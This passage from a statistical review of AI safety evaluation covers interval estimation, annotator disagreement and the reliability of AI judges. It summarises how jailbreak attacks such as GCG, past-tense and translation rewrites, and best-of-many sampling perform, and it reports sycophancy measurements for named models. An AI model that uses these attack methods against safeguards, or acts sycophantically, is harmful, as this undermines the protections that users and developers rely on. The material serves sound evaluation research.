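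An ordinary confidence interval is too narrow when many prompts are near-copies. Beyer and colleagues describe AdvBench and XSTest, two widely used prompt sets, as highly repetitive in structure. Suppose 500 prompts form 50 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between labels in the same group. The estimated unsafe rate is then only as precise as an estimate from 135 unrelated prompts. Clustered standard errors allow for this if the evaluators know which prompts belong together. However, they can't account for differences between collections if every prompt comes from the same one. Evaluators need at least a second collection to estimate those differences. If a model gives 8% unsafe responses on one collection and 14% on another, the estimated standard deviation between collections is 4.2 percentage points, although an estimate from two values is very rough.

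A confidence interval calculated from the responses cannot account for harms that the prompt set leaves out. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds an unsafe rate of 10%, but the prompts represent only 80% of the harmful requests that users send. The overall rate is then 8% plus a fifth of the unknown rate on the other requests, so it could be from 8% to 28%. Testing even a few of the missing requests narrows this range. If the model answers 20 of 50 such prompts unsafely, the overall estimate is 16%, with a 95% interval of about 3 percentage points either way.

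Public prompt sets leave out a lot, since they consist mostly of short, single messages in English. Beyer and colleagues think this is partly why simple attacks succeed, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it into another language. They also recommend including only content that most developers consider harmful, which makes comparisons fairer because no model loses points for behaviour its developer allows. But the resulting rate leaves out contested harms, so a company that wants its model to refuse those requests needs additional prompts.

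Beyer and colleagues acknowledge practical reasons for the current habits, and limited compute is an obvious one. GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt, takes 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings. But if every paper picks its own subset, other researchers have to rerun all the earlier attacks on that subset to compare results. Beyer and colleagues recommend using the full set or, where that takes too much compute, a small subset that the set's creators fix in advance. A fixed subset makes results comparable, but they all share whatever error its selection introduced.

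### A fixed benchmark or the population behind it

Whether the choice of prompts counts as an error depends on the estimand. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST report AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The best estimates of the two are often nearly the same, but their intervals differ.

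With a fixed set, the only random error comes from the model's varying responses to the same question. For the wider population, the choice of questions adds to it. Let B and W be the two parts of Miller's split, the variance between the questions' own average scores and the chance variance between responses to the same question. With n questions and K responses to each, the two variances are

fixed set: W/(nK)

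population: B/n + W/(nK)

As an invented safety example, take 1,000 prompts with an unsafe rate of 10%, B = 0.06 and W = 0.03. The 95% intervals are then:

| Responses per prompt | Rate on these 1,000 prompts | Rate on all similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 5 | ±0.5 points | ±1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±1.5 points |

With only one response per prompt, the evaluators can calculate the ±1.9 from their labels but not the ±1.1, because they can't tell how much of the variance is due to chance.

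Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three capability benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Naive intervals were too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed set of questions) but valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy across the population of questions). Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the population.

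The report also recommends generalised linear mixed models, which treat question difficulty as a random effect. In the simplest form of such a model, the probability p that model m answers question i correctly is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = aₘ − dᵢ

where aₘ is the ability of the model and dᵢ is the difficulty of the question, drawn from a normal distribution. Averaging p over that distribution gives the generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond these models gave narrower intervals than averaging did, at the price of more assumptions about the data.

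A mixed model can also separate B from W. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks: word problems about small tables, and judgements of whether an argument is valid. Compared with the argument task, the table task had more variation in scores between questions and less variation in answers to the same question. With equal numbers of questions and several responses to each, the table task would therefore have a narrower interval for the fixed set of questions but a wider one for the population of questions.

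Neither interval accounts for kinds of question missing from the benchmark. The population in the definition consists of items similar to those in the benchmark, so an evaluator who wants to make a claim about all harmful requests has to separately justify treating those requests as similar to the benchmark items. Scores also depend on the mix of questions. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, so a version of GPQA-Diamond with more chemistry would give lower scores.

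### Settings and scaffolds

The same prompts can give different results under different technical settings. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct under several settings that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate was 77% with Meta's recommended chat template (the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends), 85% with the default template of the Hugging Face software library, 71% with the model's weights stored at lower precision, and 47% without the system message. If each figure came from 100 prompts, its standard error would be 4 to 5 points, so chance could explain the smaller differences but not the fall to 47%.

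*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested a larger change: running models inside a scaffold, software that calls the model several times to plan, check or divide its work. Companies often run models this way, but most safety benchmarks send a single prompt. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and analysis and tested six models from early 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. The four benchmarks measure social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

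Each model answered the items directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, the model answers, a second call to the same model criticises the answer, and the first then revises it. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each separately, and combines the results.

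| Condition | Responses scored safe | Change from direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

The first two changes are within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance as too small to matter. The 95% interval for map-reduce's average effect is −8.1 to −6.4 points, but map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and raised the refusal score by 8.4. Although it hardly changed the average sycophancy result, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. A scaffold's average effect is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a particular model.

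Part of the fall in safety under map-reduce comes from the test, because three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it wrote the sub-questions. Gringras reran 200 bias and TruthfulQA items with the options added back to each sub-question. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, but none of it for Llama 4. The fall in the table is therefore not a good estimate of how much less safe a model would become when a company uses map-reduce for ordinary user requests, which have no answer options.

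Gringras attributes 0.5% of the variance in outcomes to the scaffold and 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. The scaffold's share is small because it is measured against the variance of individual responses, most of which averages out over many items. The four percentages in the table have a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with about 44 points for a single response. By the earlier crossover formula, the choice of scaffold would contribute more error than item sampling in any test with more than about 200 items.

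The study departed from its registered plan in several places. Gringras found that the original sycophancy items did not measure sycophancy and replaced them, added Mistral Large 2, and changed the main statistical model. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, helped build the test software. When its results are excluded, the map-reduce effect shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

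### Multiple choice against free text

Because the answer options were missing, Gringras ran a separate, exploratory experiment on response format. Five models answered 220 items twice, once with options and once in their own words.

| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
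| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Models scored higher in free text than in multiple choice on all three safety tests but lower on MMLU, so evaluators cannot apply a correction from capability tests to safety tests. The differences also include a change of scorer, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language-model judge scored the free text. A lenient judge would raise the free-text scores. A second language model audited 30 of the free-text bias responses and found no lenient labels, but no person rescored them. Elsewhere in the study, replacing the judge with a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

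Gringras also reports that format can change the ranking of models. On the 70 sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 came first in multiple choice, with 57% against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude came first in free text, with 75% against 60%. In the main study, which used up to 500 sycophancy items in multiple choice, Claude led under direct prompting by 49.0% to 42.5%. The reversal may therefore be due as much to the small selection of items as to the format. The average difference of 19.6 points between formats is better supported, since all five models moved in the same direction, by 3 to 33 points.

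### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Earlier experiments, from 2023 onward, found that changes in spacing, casing or the order of answer options could shift capability scores, sometimes by tens of points. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied 15 such changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models. They misspelled, merged or split words, deleted minor ones, inserted spaces, surrounded the prompt with extra characters, added a persona or an emotional appeal, and had a language model paraphrase the question. For the four changes most likely to damage the meaning, a language-model judge found that 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them.

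For each model and benchmark, they split the variance of the answers, scored 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question

A question adds nothing to the second part if the model answers it correctly in every version, and adds the maximum, 0.25, if the model answers it correctly in half of them. The second part made up roughly half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the method counts any variation between runs of the same prompt as an effect of the wording.

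A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure has no baseline from rerunning the same prompts unchanged, which could reorder models with similar scores by chance.

### Why wording matters in one study and hardly in another

On the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing attributed under 0.5% of the variance to wording alone. This differs from Romanou and colleagues' figure partly for the same reason as in the comparison with Yagubyan. Messing's figure is a share of the variance of an average, here over 141 items, while Romanou and colleagues' figure concerns single answers, whose changes can cancel out over the benchmark.

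The published accuracies for Claude Opus 4.5 allow a rough comparison with Messing's result. Across the original and the 15 altered versions, its average accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, or a variance of 4.5 squared points. At an accuracy of about 77%, an average over 141 questions has a sampling variance of 12.5 squared points. Wording would then account for about 27% of the total variance, far more than Messing found.

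Much of the remaining gap depends on how far the wording changes. If only the original prompt and the three paraphrases are included, the variance for Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 4.5 to 0.04 squared points, and the share from 27% to 0.3%. Romanou and colleagues' typing errors changed the prompt much more than a paraphrase did, because the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of being altered. The typing errors lowered Claude's accuracy by 4.3 points, while no paraphrase lowered it by more than 0.4. Paraphrases also had little effect on most of the open models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

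GPT-5 is an exception, with losses of 4.6 to 5.7 points on the paraphrases. But its score fell from 74% on the original to between 68% and 70.5% on ten of the 15 altered versions, whether the change was a paraphrase, a persona or a space around punctuation marks. Similar losses from such different changes suggest a common cause, perhaps some difference between the runs, more than sensitivity to particular words.

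Changing what a prompt asks for can matter more than rephrasing it. In another part of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras held the number of model calls fixed and varied only how strongly the prompts asked models to check for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias benchmark by less than 4 points for every model. The strongest lowered it by 2.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) to 22 points (Mistral Large 2), mainly because models answered "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. An evaluator could count both versions as alternative wordings of one prompt, although they ask for different things.

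The studies also varied different prompts. Messing reworded the judges' instructions for scoring existing responses, while Romanou and colleagues reworded the questions that the tested models answered. Their results therefore do not contradict each other. Neither study measured how rewording a harmful request changes how often a model refuses it, but the past-tense and translation attacks suggest that this effect can be large. In Romanou and colleagues' data, TruthfulQA, the test closest to a safety benchmark, was among those where differences between questions were larger than differences between versions.

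### Unreadable answers

Some apparent sensitivity arises because the scoring program cannot read the answer. Romanou and colleagues' program accepted a multiple-choice answer only if the model put it in a marked field. For Llama 3.1 8B, with worked examples in the prompt, adding quotation marks around the prompt cut accuracy from 33% to 11%. Random guessing among four or five options would score 20 to 25%, so the model probably often failed to produce an answer in the required form. On HumanEval, a programming test, misspelled and split words in the prompt cut one model's success rate from 37% to 1%. The models copied the broken words into their code, which failed to run even where the logic was right.

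Gringras scored unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe but also reported results without them. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers were unreadable, compared with 0.3% under direct prompting. When these answers are excluded, its multiple-choice safety score falls by 10.7 points instead of 14.7. With the same exclusion, Gemini 3 Pro's score in ReAct rises by 0.6 points instead of falling by 1.6. A limit on response length may have caused some of Gemini's unreadable answers, since they were more common with a provider that enforced such a limit.

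Suppose 57 of 1,000 responses are unreadable and 94 of the other 943 are unsafe. The unsafe rate is 10.0% if the evaluators drop the unreadable responses and 15.1% if they count them all as unsafe. Reporting both figures shows how much this choice matters, but both could be wrong. The true rate for these responses could be as low as 9.4%, if all 57 are safe. Testing more items would not narrow this range of almost 6 points if the share of unreadable responses stayed the same, but a person could check the 57 by hand in an afternoon.

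## Studies of disagreement among human annotators

Checking responses by hand and the earlier corrections for a judge's mistakes both depend on accurate human labels. But annotators often disagree about what is unsafe, and some of their errors have a common cause. Evaluators usually give all annotators the same guideline, train them in the same session, and recruit them from one company or website, where many may have similar backgrounds. Each annotator also labels many items, so one person's strictness affects all of those labels.

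### What ten annotators are worth

Suppose a guideline does not say whether changing the subject is a safe response to a harmful request. The trainer tells all ten annotators that it is, and they adopt this reading, but another trainer might have said the opposite. Across possible trainers, the shared reading shifts the measured unsafe rate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each annotator's own habits add an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points, so one annotator's total error has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 points.

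Averaging over the ten annotators reduces only the error due to each annotator's own habits. The error of the average is √(9 + 16/10), or 3.3 points, compared with 5/√10, or 1.6 points, for ten annotators with independent errors. The correlation between any two annotators is 9/25, or 0.36. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, the ten are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.36), or about 2.4 independent annotators. A hundred would be equivalent to only 2.7. The annotators would also agree about every change of subject, so their agreement score could be high despite the shared error.

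### A hundred people rating the same conversations

Most annotation projects use three to five people per item, which is too few to study how people differ. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides safety ratings from far more people per item. Testers tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation. One part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people in the United States. The other has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

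In DICES-350, raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. Under this rule, 33% of the ratings were unsafe, 60% safe and 6% unsure. The rule also turns random slips into a systematic error. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions, independently each time, would rate about 15% of safe conversations as unsafe.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted multilevel models to about 101,000 ratings by 252 people, covering all 1,340 conversations. The simplest model gives each rater and each conversation its own effect on a hidden scale of perceived danger. The published standard deviations appear to be exponentiated. Converted back, they imply that differences between raters account for about 28% of the variance on that scale and differences between conversations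 for about 32%, which fits the 59% the paper reports for the two together. The rest of the variance is specific to one person's rating of one conversation.

On these estimates, an average rater would call about 24% of the conversations unsafe. A rater one standard deviation stricter would call 47% unsafe, and one a standard deviation more lenient would call 9% unsafe. The standard deviation of the unsafe rate between raters is about 18 points. When a panel of five raters is used to estimate the average over the whole pool, the choice of raters adds a standard error of about 8 points, which labeling more conversations would not reduce. The spread between raters would probably be smaller with a clear yes-or-no guideline and less provocative conversations.

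### How much background explains

One conversation in DICES mentions a "lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but 36% of the 25 White raters. The 34-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it is not typical.

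Across the whole dataset, race alone had little clear effect, but it mattered in combination with other traits. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an unsafe rating rose 33 points, from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. However, the study had only ten Indigenous raters.

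Homan and colleagues put the share of variance explained by demographics and the phase of data collection at almost 30%. That is hard to square with another of their results. The standard deviation between raters on the hidden scale is 0.85 without demographics in the model and 0.81 with them, so knowing people's race, gender, age and education barely reduced the unexplained differences between them. (The two models may not cover the same people, because 44 raters did not report their race.)

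Later studies also found small effects of background. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts for harm, with 20 to 30 ratings for each image-prompt pair. They recruited nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. If the scores were normally distributed, 0.57 would correspond to a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers favored images on which trained raters had already disagreed.

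*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. The participants rated prompts without responses, and the researchers mostly chose borderline cases.

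Even 2.3% matters if everyone on a panel has the same traits. This source alone would give their ratings a correlation of 0.023, and 1,000 ratings would be worth about 42 independent ones. A mixed panel avoids this, but evaluators cannot predict a person's strictness well from a demographic form. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's moral values and individual rating behaviour predict their safety labels better than demographic groups do. It still treats demographics as a useful substitute, because information about values is expensive to collect.

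### More items or more people

With a fixed number of labels, evaluators can cover many items with one label each or fewer items with several. Studies of this trade-off have had conflicting results. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a general study of ranking systems by human ratings, found that rating n documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible.

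The two recommendations partly answer different questions. For an average unsafe rate, what matters besides the number of items is how many different people do the labelling, which is not the same as the number of labels per item. The estimates from Homan and colleagues' simplest model imply the following errors for 1,000 labels (990 in the third row):

| Conversations | People | Labels per conversation | Standard error of the unsafe rate |
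|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 18 points |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 6.2 points |
| 33 | 30 | 30 | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 2.2 points |

In the last row, each person labels ten conversations that nobody else labels. This design has the smallest error because it includes both many conversations and many people. But each conversation has only one label, so nobody can tell which ones people disagree about. With five labels on a particular response, the estimated share of people who consider it unsafe has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points, compared with up to 5 points with 100 labels.

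Earlier studies of the trade-off assumed that each item's ratings were independent of those for other items, as if a different person had given every rating. Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). They resampled real ratings to simulate two models, one that responded like the human raters and one with 30% of its responses changed at random. They then measured how many labels a significance test needed to detect the difference.

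Ignoring who gave which label makes a difference between models look more certain than it is. With 5,000 labels from DICES-350, a comparison of the models' accuracy gave a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately for each conversation, but 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, when it kept the same raters for all conversations. For a collection of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping the batches together in the simulation raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500.

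The best split also depended on the metric. For accuracy against the most common label, one rating per comment was enough on the social media data, but the best result on DICES used 40 per conversation. Metrics that compare the whole spread of ratings did best on DICES with 1,000 ratings divided among only ten conversations, 100 for each. Ten conversations can be enough in a simulation where the worse model's errors occur at random, but a real model may be unsafe mainly on one topic, such as medical advice, which ten conversations could easily miss.

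### Slips, misreadings and values

Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere disagreement from careless rating or a badly designed task. They removed 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 for signs of poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, and inspected their answers before removing anyone. Filtering raters by disagreement is risky because it can remove people with rare but sincere views as well as careless ones.

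Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement, which are failures to carry out the task, ambiguous guidelines, and differences in values. Their method fits simple rules to each person's labels, such as "unsafe if the response contains a false claim and changes the subject". Comparing these rules with ones fitted to expert labels shows where a person's judgement differs from the experts'. On one dataset labelled by five language models, the rules correctly predicted 71 to 83% of new labels, so they describe an annotator's reasoning only approximately.

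Some DICES-350 annotators rated the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's last reply. If a user wrote something hateful and the chatbot responded safely, these annotators still chose "unsafe". Clearer instructions would correct this, but rating the same conversations again would not, because the misunderstanding would produce the same labels.

Other raters called a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the guideline did not settle how to label them. Rewriting the guideline would make the labels more consistent, but someone has to decide which reading is right, and that decision may depend on values. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Most college-educated raters considered this unsafe, while most of those with a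 high school education or less did not. Training could make the raters agree on a label, but it would not show which group was right.

### One label or a distribution

Researchers usually treat disagreement as noise and settle it by majority vote or by adjudication, where an expert makes the final decision. Majority voting works well when annotators make independent mistakes. If nine annotators each mislabel 20% of responses independently, their majority is wrong on only 2%. Adjudication also suits an evaluation of whether a model follows a company's written policy, since the people who wrote the policy can say what it means. A filter that blocks unsafe responses has to make a yes-or-no decision even when annotators disagree.

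A majority vote does not remove shared errors. Suppose half of each annotator's mistakes come from a common misreading that affects the same 10% of responses. The majority is then wrong on just over 10% of responses. In DICES-350, the expert label and the crowd majority differed on 34% of conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The unsafe rate is therefore 26 percentage points higher by the expert labels, even though the crowd had 104 members after the exclusions.

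Li and colleagues argue that disagreement is information about what counts as harm, because it depends systematically on who the raters are and what the prompt contains. On this view, the quantity to estimate is the distribution of judgements in some population, and a majority vote discards part of it. If three people were drawn at random from the 104 to rate the lynching conversation, there is about a 37% chance that fewer than two would rate it "unsafe", and the published label would then hide the fact that most of the pool objected.

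Whether responses are scored by majority vote or by the average share of people who object can change which model looks safer. In an invented example, models A and B each give 100 responses. Everyone considers 10 of A's responses unsafe and the other 90 safe. For B, 40% of people object to each of 30 responses and nobody objects to the rest. By majority vote, the unsafe rate is 10% for A and 0% for B. By average share, it is 10% for A and 12% for B.

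A distribution also has weaknesses as a target. It includes the labels of people who misunderstood the task, and it depends on who is in the pool. DICES-350 has similar numbers of raters from several ethnic groups to allow comparisons, so its average is not the average of American users. Evaluators should therefore correct misunderstandings first, then choose between adjudicated labels, which suit a claim about compliance with a policy, and a distribution from a defined population, which suits a claim about what users would find harmful. Publishing the individual labels is safer, because readers cannot recover the distribution from the majority label alone.

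### Judges that inherit the annotators' bias

When annotators share an error, it carries over to any judge that evaluators select or correct using their labels. Suppose 150 of 1,000 calibration responses are unsafe, but the annotators all treat a change of subject as safe and so miss 50 of them. They label 10% unsafe instead of 15%. One judge has learned to do the same and differs from their labels on 20 responses. A second judge labels all 1,000 responses correctly, so it differs from their labels on 50 and appears less accurate than the first.

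| | Agreement with the annotators | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that shares their reading | 98% | at most 97% |
| Judge that is always right | 95% | 100% |

An evaluator who picks the judge with the higher agreement will pick the wrong one, and the Rogan–Gladen correction does not help. Measured against the annotators' labels, the perfect judge has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 850/900, or 94.4%, because its 50 extra detections count as false alarms. It correctly flags 15% of responses, but the correction lowers this to (0.15 + 0.944 − 1)/0.944, or 10%, the same as the other judge's corrected rate.

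In the DICES data, a judge that reproduced the crowd's majority label perfectly would agree with the experts on only 66% of the conversations. Correcting any judge's results to match the crowd instead of the experts would carry the whole 26-point gap between the two groups into the corrected results.

To detect a shared bias, evaluators need labels from people who do not share its cause. A second panel, recruited elsewhere and trained by someone else, can relabel a sample of the calibration responses. If there is no reason to trust one panel more than the other, the difference between their unsafe rates roughly estimates the error in the human labels. A Monte Carlo simulation can include this estimate as another shared input. If both panels use the same written guideline, a mistake in it will still affect both.

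## Audits of AI judges against human labels

Evaluators can check an AI judge by having people label the same responses. Developers usually do this when they release a judge and typically find high agreement. But responses to attacks can differ from the responses in that check. Some attacks produce garbled text, each tested model has its own style, and some harms are harder to recognise than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers from the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal, tests judges on responses to attacks and concludes that the judges do only slightly better than a coin flip on average.

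### Four judges and 6,642 labels

The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public test set, and sent them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attack methods: sending the request unchanged many times, adding a string of characters found by automated search, running that search with feedback from a judge, having a second model rewrite the request, and trying thousands of slightly altered versions and keeping the response that a judge rated most harmful.

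People then rated responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. Partial compliance with caveats was enough for a 3, and instructions that would fail in practice could also count. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with the labellers on safe or unsafe in 95% of them.

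The two batches add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract, although the introduction gives 6,442. The paper also swaps two percentages, printing 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The error is in the percentages rather than the counts. According to the paper, the number of responses falls with each step from rating 1 to rating 5, so ratings 1 and 2 must cover at least 40% of them, which rules out a harmful share of 78%.

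To measure accuracy, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half of them safe and half unsafe for every combination of attack and model, so guessing would score 50%. They tested four judges from the literature: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a chart caption. On a balanced set, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it was only 0.14 or 0.06.

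Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With about 137 responses per combination, each figure has a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points, so chance could explain part of this gap. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Accuracy also varied between individual requests and between harm categories, though the paper shows the category results only in a chart.

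Changing the threshold would not make the judges reliable. For JailJudge on Llama's responses, a random unsafe response had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring higher than a random safe one, depending on the attack. No threshold can separate the two groups well if their scores overlap this much.

The researchers also propose a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges label most accurately, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. They used the same labels to choose these requests and to measure accuracy on them, so accuracy on new responses would probably be lower. With about 27 responses per request, chance alone would raise the average accuracy of the best 41 of 100 equally difficult requests by roughly 5 to 9 points. Dropping the other requests also changes the estimand, because the score no longer covers harms that are hard to judge.

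### How far the coin-flip result extends

People labelled only responses that another classifier, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers filtered this way because most attempts fail, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up their budget. As a result, every safe response in the set is one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

The StrongREJECT filter would not affect the four judges' sensitivity or specificity if their mistakes were unrelated to StrongREJECT's, but different judges may well mislabel the same responses. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 160 of 1,000 responses, and half of those are really unsafe. If another judge labels 57% of the 160 correctly and 98% of the other 840, which are mostly refusals, its accuracy over all 1,000 is 91%. That figure can also mislead, because a judge that called every response safe could score up to 92%. The coin-flip result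 therefore applies to the narrower task of deciding whether a response flagged by one classifier is really unsafe.

Some judges did better in other audits. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared two types of judge on 596 human-labelled responses from the HarmBench classifier's validation set. A classifier trained for the task flagged too many responses, with a sensitivity of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5%, while general chat models with a grading prompt flagged too few. The 596 responses come from the kind of release check that the coin-flip audit describes as too easy, which may explain part of the classifier's better result.

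For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automated judges disagreed. Among the 132 that were clearly safe or clearly unsafe, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 and Llama Guard on 102, or about 78%. This is well above the 57% in the coin-flip audit, which used a different set of difficult cases. However, that audit classed every response as safe or unsafe, while the 78% excludes 108 ambiguous or partly compliant responses. Part of the gap may therefore come from borderline responses, on which people also disagree.

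### Correcting a success rate with precision alone

Precision and sensitivity together link the reported rate to the true one:

true rate = reported rate × precision / sensitivity

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision gives the share of responses that it correctly flags as unsafe. Dividing that share by the judge's sensitivity accounts for the unsafe responses it missed and gives the true rate. On Gao's 596 responses, the trained classifier had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it would report a rate 0.974/0.835 times the true rate, or 17% too high.

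The coin-flip audit multiplies attack success rates by the judge's precision but does not account for its sensitivity. In its main example, the attack that tries thousands of altered versions has the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The paper shows the corrected rates only in charts.

The researchers could not estimate sensitivity because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe. Ignoring missed harms would make the corrected rate about 3% too low with a judge like Gao's classifier, but 35% too low with a judge whose sensitivity was only 65%. Sensitivity can also depend on how the tested model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that small changes that did not affect how safe responses were could raise the share of unsafe responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If one model's style lowers the judge's sensitivity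 from 90% to 66%, that model's reported rate of unsafe responses falls by about a quarter even though the model is no safer.

Precision applies to single responses, but an attack success rate usually counts requests, and a request counts as a success if the judge flags any response to it. The audit's counts imply a precision of 22%, so a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success. A request with five has a 71% chance (1 − 0.78⁵) if the judge's errors are independent. Multiplying the attack success rate by 22% would greatly understate the chance for the second request. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, though this helps less if the same feature of the topic triggers all the flags.

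### Taking the best of many attempts

Attacks that keep the most harmful-looking of many responses can turn a small false-positive rate into a large bias. Let f be the share of safe responses that the judge wrongly flags, and suppose that the model gives only safe responses. If the judge's false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one in k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With a false positive rate of f = 1% and k = 100 attempts per request, an evaluator would report that the attack succeeded on 63% of requests, even though the model never gave an unsafe response. With one attempt per request, the evaluator would report 1%.

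One attack in the coin-flip audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. To keep the share of requests falsely counted as successes below 5%, a judge must wrongly flag no more than about one in 195,000 safe responses. An audit with a few thousand labels is too small to confirm an error rate that low.

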